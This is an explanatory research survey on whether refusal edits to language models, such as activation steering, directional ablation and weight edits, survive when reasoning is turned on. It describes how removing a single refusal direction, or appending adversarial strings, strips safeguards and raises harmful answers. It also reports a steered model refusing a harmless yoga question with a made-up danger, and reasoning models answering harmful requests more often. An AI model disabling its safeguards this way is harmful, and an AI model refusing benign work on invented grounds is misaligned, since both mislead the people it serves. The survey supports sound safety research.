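# Whether safety interventions on language models survive re-enabling reasoning

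## What it means for an intervention to survive reasoning

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks, usually because the request is harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse, and researchers can later strengthen or weaken this behaviour by changing a model's weights or the numbers it computes with them. Many recent models can also write out a chain of thought, called reasoning text below, before they answer. Researchers often locate and edit refusal with reasoning switched off. An edit survives reasoning if it still changes how often the model refuses once reasoning is back on.

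Whether an intervention survives reasoning matters in practice because some models reason by default, so a safeguard that worked in a test without reasoning may be weaker in ordinary use. Whether an edit survives also gives some evidence about where in the computation refusal arises.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 28 to 40 of them in the smaller models that researchers usually study. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it in two steps, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out in a form that simplifies to:

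x ← x + attention(x and all earlier positions)
x ← x + MLP(x)

The attention step has several heads, each of which weighs the earlier positions differently and copies information from them. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. What happens at the prompt can therefore affect a later token both through attention and through the words the model writes in between.

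Chat models receive a conversation wrapped in template tokens, fixed markers that show where the user's message, the reasoning and the answer begin and end. The few markers after the user's message are especially useful to study because the model has processed the whole request by then but hasn't written anything. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction at these positions that controls refusal in models that answer without reasoning first.

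### Switching the reasoning off

A hybrid model is one set of weights that can run with reasoning on or off. Studies usually test Qwen3, a family of openly released models from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the large models to reason, then fine-tuned them on examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning kept the markers that normally enclose it, with nothing between them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the large ones. When a user turns reasoning off, the chat template inserts the empty pair of markers, and the model answers directly after it.

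Researchers can insert the same empty reasoning span in models that have no official switch for turning reasoning off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1-type models, and *SafeChain* (2025) brought the technique into safety testing.

Another method cuts the model's reasoning short. In Qwen3, the software stops the reasoning at a length set by the user and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is limited and the model must answer now. The developers did not train the models for this, and they report that the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning emerged once the models had learned to answer both with and without reasoning.

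The remaining method, asking for an immediate answer, is the least dependable. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) examines cases in which three reasoning models overrode such an instruction on mathematics problems. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six prompting conditions and measured the share of replies that contained only an answer. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction raised that share from near zero to about 40% across five models whose reasoning was already disabled, but it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

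Turning reasoning off makes refusal easier to locate. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that when a model answers at once, its first generated token already belongs to the reply. Whether the reply starts with an apology or with compliance must therefore be determined by the boundary between prompt and response. A researcher can record activations, the intermediate numbers in the network, at that boundary and compare them across prompts without aligning reasoning texts of different lengths and contents.

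Testing with reasoning off also takes less compute. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,384 tokens per MATH500 problem with reasoning on and 958 with it off, though the shorter outputs still contained some reasoning. Harmful requests may not produce outputs this long, but a search for the best place to edit the model may test hundreds of combinations of layer and position, and each test requires generating new answers.

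Different ways of suppressing reasoning can give different results. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the official off setting with the reasoning-on prompt followed by an empty thought. For the Qwen3.5 models the two prompts were identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma they differed by a line or a flag, and these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought than with the official off setting. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret the words "some" and "or", bases its claims about the amount of reasoning only on comparisons between different caps on reasoning length. Changing the cap changes only the number of reasoning tokens, while switching reasoning on or off can also change the template or the system prompt. Sampling settings can also differ. The Qwen3 developers evaluated their models with the temperature,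 which controls the randomness of word choice, set to 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. A careful comparison of refusal rates would hold the temperature constant.

### What researchers change

The lightest interventions act on activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of some chosen vector r to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αr

If r points from answered requests towards refused ones, a positive α promotes refusal and a negative α suppresses it. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the stream has along r. With r̂ for the same vector scaled to length one,

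x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The weights stay as they were, and the researcher can limit either operation to particular layers or tokens.

Editing a model's weights makes a change permanent. Arditi and colleagues show that ablating a direction at every layer and token is exactly equivalent to editing the weights so that no part of the network writes along that direction. But a weight edit can't be limited to chosen tokens, because the same weights process the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

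Further training also changes weights, usually a great many of them. The researcher chooses the examples or rewards, and the optimiser determines which weights change. The training may or may not involve reasoning text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went through deliberative alignment, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as supervised training on reasoning that recalls and applies a safety policy, followed by reinforcement learning with a safety-aware judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on about 800,000 samples written by a larger model and has no recorded safety training of its own. There is little reason to expect an edit fitted without reasoning to hold up equally well in both models.

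### Persistence

To compare such cases one needs a measure. Let D_off be the change in the refusal rate that an edit causes with reasoning off, and D_on the change that it causes with reasoning on, each against the unedited model in the same mode. Persistence is the ratio of the two:

persistence = D_on / D_off

Suppose an edit raises refusal of harmful requests from 60% to 95% with reasoning off, and from 50% to 64% with reasoning on. The change is 35 points with reasoning off (D_off) and 14 points with reasoning on (D_on), so persistence is 14/35 = 0.4, meaning that two fifths of the effect remains. A value of 1 means that the edit works equally well in both modes, 0 means that reasoning cancels the effect, and a negative value means that reasoning reverses it. The ratio has the same interpretation for an edit that weakens refusal, where both changes are negative.

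The phrase "in the same mode" matters because switching reasoning on can change the refusal rate by itself. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score the replies of unedited Qwen3 models to harmful requests. Qwen3-32B gave harmful output in 7.63% of cases with reasoning off and 23.12% with it on. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found almost no such gap, with the rate of non-compliance changing by at most 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. These results need not conflict, since one study counts harmful answers and the other counts refusals, but nobody can assume the size of the shift in advance. In the invented example, someone who compared only the edited models would see 64% against 95% and conclude that two thirds of the protection remained. That figure mixes the effect of the edit with refusals that the model already gave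 before it.

The ratio goes wrong when a baseline lies close to 0% or 100%, as the other invented cases here show.

| Invented case | Refusal, reasoning off | Refusal, reasoning on | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% → 95% | 50% → 64% | 0.40 |
| Little room to rise with reasoning on | 60% → 95% | 92% → 100% | 0.23 |
| Little room to rise with reasoning off | 97% → 99% | 80% → 90% | 5.00 |
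| Weakening edit, little room to fall with reasoning on | 60% → 20% | 10% → 0% | 0.25 |

With a reasoning-on baseline refusal rate of 92%, the edit eliminates every remaining failure but has lower persistence than an edit that leaves 36% of harmful requests answered. With a reasoning-off baseline of 97%, one reply in a test of 100 prompts can change the result substantially. If the edited model refused 98 prompts instead of 99, the denominator would halve and persistence would double to 10. One remedy is to divide each change in refusal rate by the largest increase possible from its baseline. In the main example, the edit then removes 87.5% of the remaining compliance with reasoning off and 28% with reasoning on, a ratio of 0.32. For the 92% baseline, the corrected ratio is 1.14, so the edit no longer appears weak.

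Extreme baselines are common in this field, often by design. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested steering on 100 harmful requests, all of which their unedited model refused. Because the refusal rate started at 100%, these prompts could show how much an edit reduced refusal, but not whether an edit strengthened it.

Sampling error also makes persistence hard to estimate, because persistence is one uncertain difference divided by another. If each of the four rates in the main example came from a separate sample of 100 prompts, the 95% range around 0.4 would be roughly 0 to 0.8. Running the same prompts through the edited and unedited models usually narrows this range.

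The method used to detect refusals also affects measured persistence. Yang and colleagues checked two automatic methods against human labels on 50 replies from a reasoning model. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught 36% of the refusals, and a trained classifier caught 84%. If the phrase search caught 36% of refusals with reasoning on and all of them with reasoning off, the hypothetical 14-point gain would measure as 5 points and persistence would drop from 0.4 to 0.14, with no change in the model.

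An edit that makes a model refuse every prompt keeps its effect whether reasoning is on or off, so high persistence alone does not show that an edit succeeded. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) therefore scores models on benign prompts as well as harmful ones. Any persistence figure for an edit meant to strengthen safety also needs a score on benign prompts.

### Where refusal could be settled

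Yamaguchi and colleagues distinguish three places where a reasoning model could decide whether to refuse: the transition from the prompt to the reasoning, some point within the reasoning, and the transition from the reasoning to the answer. With reasoning off, the reasoning span is empty, so all three fall within a few neighbouring template tokens between the user's message and the answer. An edit that works there could be acting on any of the three, and turning reasoning back on separates them.

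If the model's state at the end of the prompt already determines whether it will refuse, an edit that changes refusal with reasoning off should change it about as much with reasoning on, so persistence should be near 1. However, the template differs between the two modes there. With reasoning off, a marker closes an empty reasoning span, and the start of a real chain of thought has no exact equivalent. An edit fitted to that marker could therefore lose some of its effect from the mismatch alone.

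If the model decides during its reasoning whether to refuse, the edit has altered a shortcut that the model uses only when it cannot reason. Persistence should then be low for an edit that acts only on the prompt, unless the edit also changes what the model goes on to write. Persistence should also vary from run to run, because the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought. An edit that stays active during the reasoning could even have a persistence above 1, if it shifts the text slightly at every sentence and the shifts accumulate.

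If the model makes its decision as it moves from reasoning to the answer, the prediction is less obvious. The marker that closes the reasoning appears in both modes, but it follows no reasoning in one and perhaps a thousand tokens of it in the other. An edit that acts on this marker might carry over well if the model performs the same computation there in both modes. It would carry over badly if that computation draws mainly on the reasoning text, which was absent when the researcher fitted the edit. In either case, an edit confined to the prompt should lose much of its effect.

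High persistence fits more than one of these accounts, mainly because the edits act so broadly. Yang and colleagues computed their steering vector from the last token of the user's turn but added it at every token position. Arditi and colleagues likewise ablated their direction at every position. If such an edit survives, it may have acted at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning or at the start of the answer. We can't tell where an edit took effect from where the researchers measured the direction, and weight edits and further training can't be restricted to particular positions at all.

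Restricting an activation edit to the prompt is more informative. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this for a different behaviour, following formatting rules. It took cases where a Qwen3 model obeyed a rule with reasoning on but not off, or the reverse, copied activations from the successful run into the failing one at the prompt tokens only, and let the model write its whole response again. At least one such copy fixed the response in 52% of failures on rules of exact form, such as using no commas, and in 31% of failures on rules that need planning, such as hitting a word count. The method can recover only what the model computed while processing the prompt, so one would expect the lower figure if planning depends partly on the reasoning text. However, the two groups failed in opposite modes, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

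Even an edit restricted to the prompt may affect refusal either directly or through the reasoning text. If the edit changes the text and the text then produces the refusal, the edit survives even though the decision was made during the reasoning. Separating the two routes requires changing the activations while holding the text fixed, and changing the text while leaving the activations alone. Yang and colleagues ran similar tests. They steered the model with its original reasoning kept, with the reasoning removed and with the reasoning generated again, and they also gave the unsteered model a chain of thought that it had written under steering.

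## 2024: refusal found as a direction in models that answer at once

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction in each of 13 openly released chat models. The models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example replies and others from preferences between replies, so the result does not depend on one kind of safety training. Several later experiments on reasoning models use Arditi and colleagues' method.

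### Computing the direction

The method needs two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues drew harmful requests from four public test collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. At every layer, and at every template token after the user's message, they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted:

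r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This calculation is called difference-in-means. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to one prompt, such as its topic, and keeps what separates the two sets. A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens would yield 160 candidate directions. The researchers kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced refusal when added, provided that it changed the model's other behaviour little. They then tested it on prompts they had not used to choose it.

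Ablation then removes an activation's component along r, while addition is steering with α = 1, so it adds r once. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose the mean activation is (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces the activation x = (5, 5). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation subtracts seven times r̂:

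x′ = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The component is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. Both requests are now at the same point, so the rest of this toy network must treat them the same way. In a real model they would still differ in thousands of other dimensions, which is why an edited model can respond to what the user asked. Addition moves the harmless request from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful one started.

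Arditi and colleagues applied both operations at every token. They added r only at the layer it came from but ablated it at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

### Why two tests

For the ablation test, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Unedited models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the replies. For the addition test, the researchers added the direction and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models began to refuse. When a user asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Since the request was harmless, the model seems to have made up this reason to fit the refusal.

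Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Neither test would establish much alone, because ablation could stop refusal by damaging something more general, such as the model's ability to understand the request, and addition could cause refusal through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. But if removing the direction stops refusal and adding it starts refusal, the most likely explanation is that the direction mediates the model's ordinary refusals.

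Tests of general ability make the damage explanation unlikely. In the largest model of each family, ablation changed scores on exam questions, school science and school mathematics by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

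The evidence that refusal depends on this direction was weaker when the prompt included a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, a permanent version of the ablation raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B with its default system prompt. In Llama-2 7B, whose default system prompt contains safety guidelines, the share reached only 22.6%, compared with 79.9% without the system prompt. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the guidelines did not fully explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama-2 families. Still, text in the context kept Llama-2 from giving many harmful answers even after the researchers had erased the direction everywhere. Reasoning also adds text to the context, so an edit that works on a bare prompt might lose some of its effect once the model has written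 a few hundred words of reasoning.

### Before the first word of the answer

This method suits models that answer at once because they must compute how the reply begins by the last template token. When a request is harmful, they usually begin with a stock phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

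These openings strongly affect the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues took base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no safety training, and began their replies with the first words of a refusal. The share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama-2-7B base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by making replies more likely to begin with one.

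To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models one token at a time along harmful answers. If p and q are the probabilities that the trained and base models give each possible next token, the divergence between the models at that point is

D = Σ p log(p / q)

with the sum running over all possible tokens. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. In keeping with this, when the researchers supplied more and more of the opening of a harmful answer, the chance that a trained model would go on with it rose from near zero to over 50%. They trace the pattern to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a bad start.

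Safety training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. But if ordinary training acts mainly on the first tokens a model generates, its effect on a reasoning model is unclear, because those tokens belong to the reasoning and the reply starts much later.

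The signal that triggers the opening seems to gather in the template tokens just before it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models with harmful and harmless instructions of matched length. They first measured how attention from the final prompt position was divided between the instruction and the template. On harmful requests, many heads shifted attention from the instruction to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention shifted from a noun in the request to the template word that introduces the assistant's turn.

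Attention patterns show only where a head takes information from, so Leong and colleagues also tested whether that information affects compliance. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its heads read from either the template or the instruction with the corresponding information from a harmless request. A linear probe then estimated from the final activation whether the model would comply. Replacing the template information in a few important heads changed the estimate a lot, while replacing the instruction information changed it much less in most of the models. Similar replacements while the model wrote its reply led it to answer many harmful requests, even though their wording was unchanged.

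The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information they carry about harm must come from the instruction. The experiment suggests that most of this information has already reached the template by the last position, so changing the instruction's activations there comes too late. Template tokens also carry this information when they appear later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless content far more clearly than activations at the last ordinary word, and the separation grew as the reply went on.

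### Recognising harm and refusing

Difference-in-means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal when a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. The two averages then differ in both respects, so r could represent either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's message, the activations for these prompts were closer to those for other prompts with the same harmfulness. At the last of the template tokens that follow the message, they were closer to those for prompts that the model had also refused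 or also answered. When the researchers left out these template tokens, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and by 14.7 to 16.7 percentage points in the other two models. This fits the finding that template tokens help to trigger refusal, though an unfamiliar prompt format could also disrupt a model in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues then computed one difference-in-means direction at each position. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Harmfulness steering worked much less well in the other two models.

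In a further test, the researchers reversed the usual link between harm and refusal. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer was "No", a word typical of refusals, for a harmless instruction and "Certainly" for a harmful one. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model classified them as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction thus seems to make the model decline a request without changing its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

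Arditi and colleagues computed their direction at the template tokens, so it probably reflects refusal more than harmfulness, and editing it may leave the model's recognition of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on up to 400 examples of compliance answered new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed. If a model can express that remaining signal in its reasoning, it might refuse again despite the edit.

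### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, but models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that are beyond their abilities or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13 to one general safety direction.

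The directions nevertheless had much the same effect when the researchers added them. Without steering, Gemma refused half of the 100 harmful test prompts and half of the 100 benign ones. With strong steering along any of the eleven directions, it refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the benign ones. The refusals varied more in wording than in number. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it was not human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

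Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. They propose that all refusals share these core features, while other features determine the style of refusal. Under this explanation, different directions act as a single control because each changes those shared features.

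That conclusion partly reflects how refusal was measured. A score that records only whether the model refused can show only one dimension of control, and at high steering strength almost every prompt counts as refused whichever direction the researcher adds. Removing directions, called ablation, distinguishes them better than adding them. In Gemma, removing the directions for hate speech and crime eliminated refusal on the test prompts, while removing those for four non-safety categories left 34% to 45% of the harmful prompts refused. Llama refused 50% of harmful prompts before ablation and between 35% and 64% afterward, whichever direction the researchers removed. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal.

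Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, got a different result on the same Llama model. Ablating one direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. They used different prompts and chose the direction differently, so the failure that Joad and colleagues saw may be due as much to their particular directions as to Llama. A single vector did not work as well for mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence because it mentions something dangerous. The directions for these refusals varied from task to task, and their average had a similarity of only 0.41 to the direction for harmful requests.

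Joad and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Wollschläger and others, in which several independent directions, forming a cone, could each control refusal. There is therefore good evidence that one direction is often enough to switch refusal of plainly harmful requests on or off, but only weak evidence that a model has a single representation of refusal. This affects how to interpret low persistence, because a model that refuses again with reasoning on might be using a mechanism that the edit did not change.

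### Controlling refusal and computing it

A direction can control refusal even if the model computes whether to refuse somewhere else. Cutting the wire from a thermostat to a boiler stops the heating, and putting a current through the wire starts it, but the thermostat measures the temperature. Ablating or adding the direction could likewise act on a signal that an earlier step has already produced.

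Arditi and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in the smallest of their Qwen models. They projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most. On harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the user's instruction. When the researchers appended a string of characters designed to defeat refusal, the heads' attention shifted to that string and their contribution dropped. This traces the signal back to heads that carry information from the request to the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show what first marks the request as harmful.

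Other researchers look for refusal in the weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) lists six studies of whether safety behaviour occupies particular subsets of a model's parameters. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this by copying some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart of the same design that lacked the safety training, then counting the resulting refusals. Their largest test used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying no weights would give 0 refusals and copying all of them would give 100.

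| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused, of 100 | Benign prompts refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP, strongest block of four layers | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights clearly account for more refusals than the attention weights, and smaller tests on a second pair of models gave the same result. The MLP weights also account for many of the mistaken refusals. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) had already reported that the neurons that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness. But neither kind of weight alone was enough for at least 31 of the 100 harmful prompts, which suggests that the two work together.

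The evidence on depth is less clear. Zong and colleagues emphasise a block of MLP layers about a third of the way through the network, which came first in all six of their searches for the most useful block. But its lead in the large test was small, with 13 refusals restored against 11 for the next best block. In the second pair, no single block restored more than 2 refusals out of 30, and on one benchmark none restored any, so a tie-break decided the winner. The two pairs also differ in which half of the network matters more. In the large test, the second half restored more refusals than the first, although the favoured block lies in the first half. In the second pair, on one benchmark, the first half restored 18 refusals out of 30 and the second half none. Nor were the blocks' effects additive, since in the large test six of the seven MLP blocks gave 64 refusals and all seven gave 61.

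The findings about MLP weights and attention heads could both be right, because the transplant measures what safety training changed, while the head analysis measures what writes to the refusal direction at one position. Attention heads inherited from the base model could carry information about a request to the template tokens, where retrained MLPs turn it into refusal. Neither experiment tests that combination, and Zong and colleagues say their method shows where the model stores safety-relevant information, not how it computes with it. Their large test also used reasoning models. Changed weights act at every token, so the 61 refusals could have arisen in the prompt, the reasoning or the answer.

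## 2025: what switching reasoning off changes inside a model

Before hybrid models, researchers studying how reasoning affects refusal usually had to compare two models, such as a chat model and a version of it with extra training on reasoning. Any difference could come from either the extra training or the reasoning. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 avoid this problem because the weights are the same in both modes and the prompts differ by only a few template tokens. Apart from chance, a difference in refusal must therefore come from those tokens or from the text the model writes after them.

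In September 2025, Yan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. They counted harmful answers from four models, then looked inside the smallest for signals that accompany refusal.

### Harmful answers in the two modes

The main test used HEx-PHI, a public set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each reply on a five-point scale, and replies rated 3 or more counted as harmful. Yan and colleagues also used 200 requests from HarmBench and 52 from AgentHarm, two other public test sets. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

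| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39 → 22.94 | 13.50 → 22.61 | 25.00 → 30.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76 → 15.72 | 14.50 → 19.00 | 23.08 → 26.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63 → 23.12 | 4.52 → 30.21 | 13.46 → 28.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41 → 14.10 | 10.50 → 15.30 | 17.31 → 21.15 |

In all twelve comparisons, harmful answers were more common with reasoning on. On AgentHarm, three of the four models gave only two or three more harmful answers. But the rates varied by less than 1% between runs, so randomness in generation can't explain the larger gaps.

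Baselines this far apart would distort persistence. An edit that eliminated every harmful answer from Qwen3-32B on HarmBench in both modes would have a persistence of 30.21/4.52, or 6.7.

Yan and colleagues think reasoning leads the model to work out how to fulfil a request. In one of their examples, a user asked Qwen3-4B for a way to trade GameStop shares with borrowed money while ignoring the risks. The model refused when reasoning was off, but began to work out how such a trade would operate when reasoning was on. They also blame shortcuts in the reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first impression instead of re-examining it. To test this, they inserted sentences that encouraged or discouraged three such shortcuts before eight models answered. Harmful answers were about 10 points more common with encouragement, on average, but most of that difference came from model families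 other than Qwen3. For the two Qwen3 models tested, the average difference works out at about 0.2 points, so shortcuts are a weak explanation for the gap between Qwen3 with reasoning on and off.

The wording of the requests seems to matter more. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI fell from 22.94% to 5% when the researchers added a sentence stating a malicious purpose to each request. So the model can still refuse after reasoning, and it would have refused many of the requests it answered harmfully if their purpose had been explicit.

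### A different result from SafeRBench

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that whether reasoning makes a model's answers riskier depends on the model's size. They used 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six topics and three levels of risk, and scored each answer on how risky it was, how easily someone could act on it and whether it contained an explicit refusal. Reasoning made the answers of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier. It lowered the risk and increased refusals in mid-sized models, but raised the risk in the largest, with 235 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute the increase in the largest model to a tendency to help at all costs, in which the model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose.

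Yan and colleagues tested four mid-sized models on this scale, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, yet reasoning made them less safe. The two studies used different requests, judges and sampling settings, any of which could help explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues' method of counting refusals probably doesn't explain it. They searched for stock phrases, which misses many refusals by reasoning models, so it would tend to hide an increase in refusals with reasoning on rather than create one.

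The claim about size also has limited support, because it rests on one model at each end of the range. The largest model has a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. That design alone can't explain the model's result, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same kind of design and got the best overall safety score of the 19 reasoning models in the study.

*SafeRBench* also reports that, with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave no explicit refusal in 70.21% of its replies, but the average risk of its answers was only 10.22 on a scale from 0 to 100. Many replies must therefore have been neither refusals nor seriously harmful. For example, a model might reinterpret a request and answer a safer version. So an edit's persistence value could be quite different for refusals and for harmful answers.

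### The signal in the empty span

To see where the two modes diverge, Yan and colleagues built two probes for Qwen3-4B. Each uses a difference-in-means direction d, computed in the same way as the refusal direction, and scores an activation x by its dot product with d:

s = d · x

One probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The other uses only harmful requests and separates those the model refused from those it answered. Each probe's threshold between its two classes comes from the average scores of the examples used to build that probe.

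The harmfulness probe worked across tokens and layers with reasoning on or off, so the model still represents a request as harmful when it reasons. With reasoning off, the refusal probe gave clearly different scores to refused and answered requests in the later layers, particularly at the marker that ends a message and inside the empty reasoning span. With reasoning on, the two groups' scores overlapped when averaged over the tokens of the reasoning text.

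Yan and colleagues conclude that tokens outside the reasoning text contribute substantially to refusal. This is plausible when reasoning is off, and it fits earlier evidence from Leong and colleagues that chat models gather information about harm in the template tokens. In a hybrid model, the empty reasoning span is effectively part of the template.

The overlap with reasoning on is harder to interpret. An average over hundreds of tokens can hide a strong signal at a few of them, such as a sentence in which the model writes that it should decline. The empty span also comes immediately before the reply, where one would expect a signal of what the model is about to write, while most of the reasoning text comes much earlier. Comparing the marker that closes the reasoning span in both modes would be fairer. The number of answered requests was also small. At the rates in the table, 120 test requests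 would produce roughly 18 harmful answers with reasoning off and 28 with it on.

### The heads that attend to it

Yan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that might use the signal in the empty span. For each head, they recorded which earlier position received the most attention when Qwen3-4B generated its first token. In one example, a head attended most to the template word "assistant" with reasoning on and to the empty span with reasoning off. They found a similar shift in many heads, which they called refusal heads. The heads that showed it most often were in the lower layers.

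The selection method does not show that these heads serve refusal. The empty span exists only with reasoning off, so no head can attend to it with reasoning on, and a head that simply attends mostly to recent tokens would show the same shift. The first generated token also begins the reply when reasoning is off, but begins the reasoning text when it is on. The researchers selected the heads using only harmful prompts, so we don't know whether the same heads attend to the span when a request is harmless.

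Removing the heads is therefore the more important test. Yan and colleagues blocked the output of the selected heads and, for comparison, of the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. Blocking the selected heads lowered the refusal probe's score at the empty span more than blocking random heads did, which suggests that the selected heads help build the signal the probe detects. Yan and colleagues describe this as a significant reduction in refusal rates, but they did not count refusals, so we don't know whether the model would have answered more harmful requests. They also ran the test only with reasoning off, so we can't calculate persistence.

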